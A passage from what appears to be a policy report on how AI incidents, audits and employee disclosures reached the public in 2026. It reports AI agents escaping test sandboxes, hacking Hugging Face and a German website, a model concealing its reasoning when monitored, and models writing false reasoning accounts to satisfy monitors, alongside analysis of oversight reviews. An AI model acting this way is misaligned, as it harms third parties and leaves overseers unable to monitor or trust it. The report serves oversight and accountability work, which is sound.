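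The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats OpenAI's test as covered by this exclusion. That reading is debatable, because OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill and did not want its models to escape. Even if the exclusion does not apply, the state would have to show both deception and the higher risk. New York's definition closely follows California's, so an identical accident in 2027 might not have to be reported there either.

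The European case is less clear. A cyberattack on another company looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI has signed the Code. But lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. The argument that it doesn't is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model involved, because a first group of approved customers was already using a version of it. However, it is unclear whether any of them were in the EU.

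KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no comparable rule requires an AI developer to tell the public that its model did the hacking. A victim can describe what happened to its own systems, but only the developer can explain what the model was doing there and whether it had escaped before.

### Near misses and ordinary operations

All the dates in the last column fall after the break-in, so a report filed on any of them could have helped officials respond but could not have prevented the attack. The next table shows when reports would have been due if the rules had covered OpenAI's earlier warning signs.

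| What OpenAI's staff noticed | 72-hour rule | Five-day rule | 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access without permission, about 26 May | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| First alarm, 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| Agents in control of an internal system, 5 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |

A deadline of 72 hours or five days would have required OpenAI to report any of the three signs before the first break-in on 11 July. A 15-day deadline would have required a report by then only for the sign in May. An official who received a report on 8 July could have asked why OpenAI had resumed its tests the day before. SB 53 would not have let the official stop the tests, but the question might have led OpenAI's senior staff to connect the alarms sooner.

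Kolt and colleagues included near misses in their reporting scheme for a similar reason. It is hard to decide what counts as a near miss. If developers had to report every odd action by an agent, officials would receive far more reports than they could read, and companies might look less hard for such actions. A narrower duty could cover any model that reaches the internet or takes control of a system without permission. Staff can recognise either event without judging how close it came to causing a catastrophe.

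Even a good rule requiring companies to report near misses would reveal little about ordinary operations, such as how many tests a company runs with safeguards off, who watches them, and how often staff dismiss an alarm. Overseers need those facts to interpret the failures. In the autumn, OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is about one failure in ten if it ran 800 comparable tests, but about one in 10,000 if it ran 800,000. The quarterly summaries of internal use that California requires could provide some of this information, as could employees who speak up.

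A developer also cannot report an incident it has not noticed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until nine days later. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion too, the reporting period might have started much later or not at all.

A lack of reports also doesn't mean that there were no incidents. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models, according to KQED. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by late August, Meta, which had disclosed no such failure in July, had said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, as had Anthropic.

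### Whether to publish or investigate first

On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted more details than OpenAI's announcement had given, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided reporters' questions the day before, saying that the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report after it finished a review with outside advisers, but gave no date. By the end of the month, security researchers and executives across the industry were pressing OpenAI to share what it had learned (Fortune, 2026). Other developers were running similar tests, so they had practical reasons to want to know quickly what had failed.

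There were also good reasons to investigate first. Early accounts of an accident are often wrong, and some accounts of this one needed correcting. OpenAI's announcement (2026) called the more capable of its models "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon get it. A week later the company clarified that the model was a research prototype never intended for release. KQED repeated a Bloomberg report that three models had taken part, while OpenAI's report in August named two. Publishing technical details could also have helped criminals use the same flaws before anyone had repaired them. In late July, OpenAI was still finding accounts on other services that its models had used, and was notifying the services' owners.

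These reasons justify delaying the technical details and any firm conclusions, but they do not apply to the dates of the earlier alarms. OpenAI's staff had dealt with the alarms of 27 June and 5 July, and the company could have mentioned them on 21 July without helping an attacker. The public learned the full sequence of warnings 36 days later. Knowing it earlier would have changed how people saw the accident, because missing several alarms is a different problem from having no warning.

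Hugging Face showed that a company can disclose an attack before it finishes investigating. It said in its first notice that it was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data. Less than two weeks later, it published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed. OpenAI arguably had more to investigate, since its agents had also attacked OpenAI's internal systems. The EU Code's sequence of a first report, updates and a final report would suit such a case. Because these reports go to the AI Office, a developer can include details that it cannot yet safely publish.

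### What subpoenas and lawsuits have added

State officials soon asked for more than OpenAI had volunteered. Fifteen states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. It says OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, which OpenAI denies. Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, two days before the technical report came out.

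By 30 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). On 14 October it sent both companies document demands, each more than 50 pages long. It wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and documents on privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency confirmed the demands to CBS News, and OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

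The FTC can investigate any business practice that may be unfair or deceptive to consumers, without having to show that an accident was catastrophic. This probably explains its interest in marketing materials. If a company told customers that it tested models in secure conditions while its own records showed repeated escapes, the discrepancy could support a case. Nothing that the companies gave the FTC appears to have become public by early December, so outsiders do not know whether the demands produced anything that the companies had not already disclosed. The agency uses such demands to prepare for possible lawsuits, so any new facts may come out only if it sues.

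In early October, the president's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, told AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix them. This is stricter than any of the deadlines above, but it is unclear what legal force the instruction has or what counts as an incident.

California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, is the best public evidence so far of what legal compulsion has achieved. The figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from the state's complaint, and OpenAI's July statements included no such count. But the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, the state's subpoenas produced little more than public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

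OpenAI disputes this account. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a company statement, reported by CNBC, that OpenAI had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified affected organisations. The company also said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can publish a thorough report on one incident and still withhold the records of 80 others. If the case proceeds, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce those records.

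## Outside reviewers who see confidential evidence

A company that does not want to publish its records can let an outside reviewer read them and publish only a conclusion. Anthropic has such an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In September 2026, Anthropic and five other companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside audits.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives commercial secrecy and the risk of misuse as the company's reasons for not publishing everything. Anthropic wants reviewers to understand its systems about as well as it does, and to share their reasoning about the risks.

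### How much a favourable verdict tells the public

Someone who reads only the verdict has to trust that the reviewer could have found a serious problem and would have reported it. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 risk reports (developers' written arguments about how much danger their models pose) wrongly conclude that the risk is low. Suppose also that a reviewer approves all 80 sound reports and objects to 16 of the 20 wrong ones. The reviewer approves 84 reports, four of them wrong, so an approved report has about a 5% chance of being wrong.

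If the reviewer sees so little evidence that it catches only 20% of the wrong reports, it approves 96 reports, 16 of them wrong. The chance that an approved report is wrong rises to about 17%, only slightly below the 20% the public would have assumed with no review.

A reviewer that finds 80% of the wrong reports but keeps quiet about three-quarters of them, perhaps for fear of losing access, also ends up at 17%. The public cannot tell this reviewer from the one that saw too little, so it needs to know what a reviewer could see and was free to say.

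### Levels of access

| What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can judge | What the reviewer can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the argument holds together and matches the company's public promises | Anything the company removed before publication |
| The full internal report | Whether the removed passages change the conclusion | Facts the company left out of its own report |
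| The report and selected internal records | Whether the company's figures match those records | Records the company did not select |
| Internal data and interviews with staff | How the company works in practice, and where people and data disagree | Problems that staff have not noticed or do not mention |
| Continuing access like an employee's | Whether practices last, and whether incidents go unreported | Anything the company keeps from most of its own staff |

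Reviewers can add their own evidence at any level. In a March 2026 review of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage Anthropic's work, METR (2026) combined confidential material with its own measurement of how long a task the model could complete.

Outside reviewers can reject a company's argument and still accept its conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed this argument with access to some non-public material and found it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the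 model could not do such work in key fields.

METR had its deepest access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

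### METR's October review of misalignment risk

The best example of what a reviewer can learn from an unredacted report concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, contains a section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. The section centres on Mythos 5 and a model that the public version calls only "Model 2". It makes eight claims, most of which concern three barriers to catastrophe:

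- The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and that Anthropic has not detected, is very unlikely.
- If a model is misaligned, monitoring and other safeguards are likely to limit the harm. For broad misalignment that nobody has detected, Anthropic says only "somewhat likely".

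*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. The reviewers, who worked for METR, published it on 20 October. Anthropic gave them only the internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had engaged them before it announced the deeper access that METR now has.

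The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In the example above, they were closer to the reviewer who catches 20% of wrong reports than to the one who catches 80%.

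A conclusion based on limited capabilities also goes out of date sooner than one based on good safeguards, because every more capable model weakens it. The review came out about three months after the period it covered, and Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in the meantime. The public therefore learned that the risk had probably been low in July, but not whether it was still low.

The confidential version most affected the reviewers' opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. The public report has an appendix on how the company watches its models and blocks dangerous actions, but Anthropic withheld some examples from it. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which someone with only the public version could not have known. They could share this conclusion publicly without revealing details that would have helped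 an attacker, or even a model trying to avoid detection.

Anthropic gave METR feedback before publication. In response, METR made minor wording changes and improved part of its method, but did not change any of its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

### When the company removes the evidence

Anthropic used its right to redact in November, when METR published the results of its eleven-week study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said this material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster.

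The main estimate is public. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence is also public. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, it found a speedup of 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

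An outside researcher can examine the benchmark trend but not the rest of the evidence. This matters more than usual because METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they would not if Anthropic had simply cut the passages.

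This much secrecy is avoidable. In a pilot study early in 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it points out, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the conclusions. A company's research speed is probably harder to discuss openly than its safeguards, because the evidence includes the methods that competitors most want.

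METR's access also showed that a public statement can be accurate and still mislead. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which counts in the company's favour. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

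The wording mattered because Anthropic sets thresholds for automated research in its own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. A reviewer's judgment of whether a company has met its own standard means less when the company can revise that standard.

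### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the EU's Code of Practice, are not on the list.

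The accord describes four layers of control but originally set no dates for them. The companies agreed on deadlines with the president's AI task force in early December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By then SpaceX had acquired xAI and was taking part in its place.

| Layer | Deadline | What the companies have left open |
|---|---|---|
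| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards will be |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Whether it can stop work that fails a check |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | When the audit must be finished |
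| An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether anyone outside the company will see the reports |

The accord imposes no regulatory requirements or penalties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, laws may eventually make sense. David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

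The deadlines are in an awkward order, so a company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. The auditor could use that month to learn how the company works. If it helped write the standards instead, it would later be judging its own work, which financial auditors are not allowed to do.

The accord also leaves out much of what makes METR's reviews useful to the public. An auditor could satisfy the third layer by giving the board committee a confidential report. The directors could then order changes, but regulators and the public might learn only that an audit had taken place. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a redacted audit every year.

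### Who chooses, pays and publishes

Anthropic chose METR and decides what METR's staff may see. METR took no payment for the November study, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially.

Anthropic has also chosen SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation, which a test of independence would miss if it covered only share ownership and financial dependence.

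The terms for publication improved during 2026. In October, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic can no longer veto the team's reports. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) puts the team at six people. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depend on the missing material. This makes it hard for a company to hide a bad result completely, though redactions could still make the result hard to understand.

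In September, Amodei compared reviewers of this kind to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks conflicts of interest would probably force METR to step aside if its staff had to be as independent as financial auditors.

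METR's published work is some evidence that it is not too close to the companies it reviews. It has said publicly that one risk report had inadequate evidence, that another made the monitoring look better than it was, and that a threshold may have been crossed without Anthropic saying so. But nobody can count the criticisms that a reviewer softened or did not make.

The objection about staff is harder to dismiss. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about 27 person-weeks, spent mostly on one question at one company. Examining four areas of risk at six companies in the same depth would take about 650 person-weeks, or 13 people working for a year. If the models changed enough to need a new review every quarter, the work would take more than 50 people. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them work for the companies. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that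 evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

Gyges is also right that a bank supervisor differs from METR in legal authority. A supervisor can stay when the bank wants it to leave, and can order the bank to change. METR can publish a bad finding, but Anthropic decides how to respond. METR expected its criticism of the February report to lead to changes in the document, and it published both its original and updated reviews so that readers could compare them. By then Opus 4.6 was already on sale. These arrangements don't oblige a company to delay a model when a reviewer finds the case for its safety inadequate.

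### What other kinds of audit suggest

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that outside experts check developers' claims and practices using deep and secure access to non-public information. It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of limited length, and the highest is continuous verification that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

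If companies had to state the level of each audit, readers could tell a light review of one document from months of investigation. METR's continuing access at Anthropic is similar in length to the higher-level audits. But Anthropic supplies the METR team's computers and workspace, and nothing published shows that the arrangement could withstand deliberate deception.

Financial auditing has long had the problem that companies choose and pay their own reviewers. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also made independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, required the lead partner to change every five years, and created a public board to inspect auditors. The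 White House accord has a version of the independent-director requirement but no equivalent of the inspection board.

Studies disagree on whether fees for other services compromise auditors' independence. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that American companies that paid their auditors more for such services showed more signs of manipulating their earnings. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between these fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a company might fail. They suggested that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they gained from pleasing a client. Outside reviewers of AI models also have reputations to protect, but it is unclear who could sue them for approving an unsafe model, whereas investors can sue a financial auditor after a company collapses.

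Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the pollution measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

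AI companies could copy the common fund fairly easily. New York will charge registered developers for the running costs of its new office, and a similar levy could pay reviewers selected by a public body. Random assignment would be harder while so few organisations can do the work, and a second team would need access to the same confidential records to repeat a measurement. AI reviewers also have no agreed limit to compare their results with, as pollution auditors do in the law. METR had to judge whether Anthropic's argument was good enough, and honest experts may disagree about that.

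## What reaches the public through company documents and employees

METR's staff can read records at Anthropic that the public will never see. Everyone else learns about a frontier model mainly from what its developer publishes and from employees who talk. Companies choose what goes into their documents and usually publish them only when they release a model. Employees can speak at any time, but they often do so anonymously and without evidence that others can check.

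### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

A system card covers a model's tests, risks and safeguards, but it usually gives much less detail about the training data, how staff already use the model, or what went wrong during development.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew it was being monitored, according to a letter to Sam Altman published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026). Advanced models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check that text for signs of cheating or deception. Developers have less to check if a model does more of its reasoning in internal calculations that never become words.

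This was unflattering to publish, but it followed a standard that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had helped to set. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper that asked developers to report how well others can monitor their models' reasoning. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* had already reported part of this before the launch, describing a technique that improved Astra's performance and also made it reveal less of its "thinking". Pachocki responded that OpenAI was committed to keeping its models' written reasoning interpretable, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026).

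OpenAI does not appear to have said how long its staff had used Astra before the launch, so readers cannot tell whether the company finished its safety tests before staff began to rely on the model or some months afterwards.

A system card also describes one model while the company moves on to the next. OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, six days before it launched Astra. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI mentioned this to reporters on 8 September, during a briefing about a mathematical result. The public learned about the training run 11 days after it began, which is unusually early, but only because OpenAI chose to mention it.

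### How the Transparency Index scores companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, is the best-known attempt to measure how much AI companies publish. Its latest edition, released in December 2025, gives 13 companies a score out of 100 for what they disclose about their flagship models, on subjects including training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models. The Index team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

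*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average transparency score of 40, down from 58 the year before. The companies fell into three groups, scoring around 75, 35 and 15, and IBM came first (Stanford University, 2025).

The 18-point fall probably overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. The researchers revised their criteria for the first time since 2023, adding questions about data acquisition, usage and monitoring, and they included new companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* mentions the new criteria but still concludes that some companies have become much less open. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, which harder questions might partly explain but the addition of new companies cannot.

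Companies disclosed least about their training data and training compute. The lack of compute figures affects research, and it also means outsiders have to estimate whether a model is above the compute threshold in California's and New York's laws.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open than the other nine. They scored about five times as many points on average for disclosing how they build their models. One possible reason is that business customers ask about this before they sign a contract. Four companies are too few to be sure.

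### Why a higher score may not help anyone decide

The Index measures how much a company discloses across many subjects, but someone making a decision may need just one fact. Suppose a company raises its score from 50 to 60 by publishing details of its data suppliers, energy use and customers, but does not mention that its agents escaped from three tests. The new disclosures do not help a regulator decide whether the company can safely run more tests, and they may lead the regulator to trust it more.

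A high score also does not mean that a company has the most important information. IBM's models are much less capable than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so even complete openness from IBM would reveal little about the most dangerous systems. And because the Index examines flagship models, a company could get a full score while using a stronger model internally that the Index does not cover.

Blumenthal's letter shows which facts a legislator still lacked six days after Astra's launch. The senator asked for:

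- every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped and acted without authorisation, which would show whether the July attack on Hugging Face was an exception;
- what OpenAI had done to assess how Astra's new design would affect oversight, which would help Congress decide whether to set a standard for monitoring;
- any recommendations from the board's safety committee that the company had rejected or not carried out, which would show how much influence the committee has.

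None of these questions is about Astra's test scores. The first became more pressing the day after the launch, when Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another. According to the Reuters report, quoted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026), OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. Researchers found nearly 20,000 of the agents' posts, which suggest that OpenAI knew about the site by June.

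Longer documents can make an omission harder to notice, because a reader of 200 pages of test results could reasonably assume that the company had included everything important. Companies could reduce this problem by marking each question on a fixed list as answered, withheld or not yet investigated.

### What employees disclosed in the summer of 2026

In a letter dated 16 September and published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), 20 organisations asked the Senate for binding safety standards, citing "multiple whistleblower accounts" without listing them. The accounts that became public around that time differed greatly in how much evidence came with them.

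The account with the best evidence concerned warnings inside OpenAI. Months before the July incident, two employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Reporters saw the messages, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible for OpenAI to release the models on time. The two employees told the newspaper that the company added no security measures. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces that passage.

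A system card would probably not include an exchange like this, and California's required quarterly summaries might not either, because an employee's email is not a formal risk assessment. The emails show that executives had a relevant warning, but not how many other warnings they received or how many of those proved wrong. According to Yang (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, OpenAI replied that it takes every safety concern seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and has slowed some of its AI development.

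An OpenAI employee told *Time* magazine that, although the July attack looked like a warning shot from outside, "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI's first announcements left these incidents out, and nobody outside the company could check the claim at the time. Senator Blumenthal quoted it when he asked OpenAI for a full list of incidents, and California's complaint later supported it with a count of more than 80 losses of control.

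Other employees raised concerns under their own names but offered judgements more than new facts. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in early September. Coxon wrote in a post that neither company was acting responsibly, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) dates the post to a Tuesday, while Nolan dates it to the day before.

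Two researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior employees were more worried. Hubinger's statement about the plan is the most useful of these disclosures, because a senior insider is well placed to know whether a plan exists and Anthropic could easily disprove the statement by publishing one. His estimate of more than 10% is personal, and colleagues with the same information might give very different numbers.

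Many employees shared the worry. Nolan notes that in July, more than 1,300 people working at frontier AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

David Robinson, who by his own account led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in early October. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI's method of releasing products and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures are growing as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) also reports the company's response that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson's criticism suggests that a company can publish detailed safety reports while the person in charge of writing them thinks its whole approach is unsafe, though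 it does not show that the reports were inaccurate.

### The Axios report of 24 November

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, according to the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The report is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the companies.

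Outsiders already knew that both companies had powerful unreleased models. One had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and others had attacked Hugging Face. The report added several things:

- The sources said that the internal models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that the companies were struggling to make them safe enough to release.
- In internal tests, the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain or control.
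- The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning entirely, or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.
- Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

The debate about internal use matters most for disclosure. If a company stopped releasing its best models, the system cards and outside tests that come with a release would stop too. California and New York would still receive their confidential summaries, but the public might hear about the models only from employees.

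Nobody outside the companies could check how serious the problems were. The report does not name the models or give failure rates. The number of sources does not show how many employees share the view. If the two companies had 10,000 employees in total and only 2% were this worried, that would still be 200 people, many more than Mills needed. Worried employees are probably also more willing to talk to a journalist than contented ones.

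The claims fit what the companies have disclosed elsewhere. OpenAI had reported that Astra was harder to monitor, and both companies had admitted that models escaped from tests. These disclosures make it likely that the problems exist, but not that they are as severe as the most worried sources believe. The sources disagreed about whether researchers can solve the problems.

Neither company's quoted reply disputes the main claims. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic also said it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. The anonymous sources had thus indirectly led Anthropic to disclose a fact that no American law required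 it to publish.

### Which employees the law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously within the company.

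New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, but the state's general employment law partly makes up for this. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, but New York is an exception. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, have their headquarters in California.

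The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more employees and more kinds of danger than SB 53. It would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The table compares the two.

| Situation | SB 53 | Federal bill, if passed |
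|---|---|---|
| A safety tester tells a federal agency that a model could help to kill more than 50 people | Protects the tester | Protects the tester |
| The tester warns the agency that a model may break into other companies, with no deaths and less than $1 billion in damage | Protects the tester only if the developer appears to have broken SB 53 | Protects the tester if the danger is substantial and specific |
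| A product engineer with no safety duties gives the first warning | Does not protect the engineer | Protects the engineer |
| The tester gives either warning to a journalist | Does not protect the tester | Does not protect the tester |

The case in the second row resembles the attack on Hugging Face, so a tester who foresaw that attack might have had no protection under SB 53. The last row covers the people who spoke to Axios and *The New York Times*. Limiting protection to official channels keeps dangerous technical details out of the news, but it also means the disclosures from which the public learned most in 2026 were probably among the least protected.

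The Senate referred Grassley's bill to its health and labour committee on the day he introduced it, and the bill tracker wtfvote.us lists no later action on its page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The amendment also covers contractors. Neither measure appears to have become law by early December 2026. In October 2026, three House members introduced a separate bill for whistleblowers at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

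### What speaking can cost

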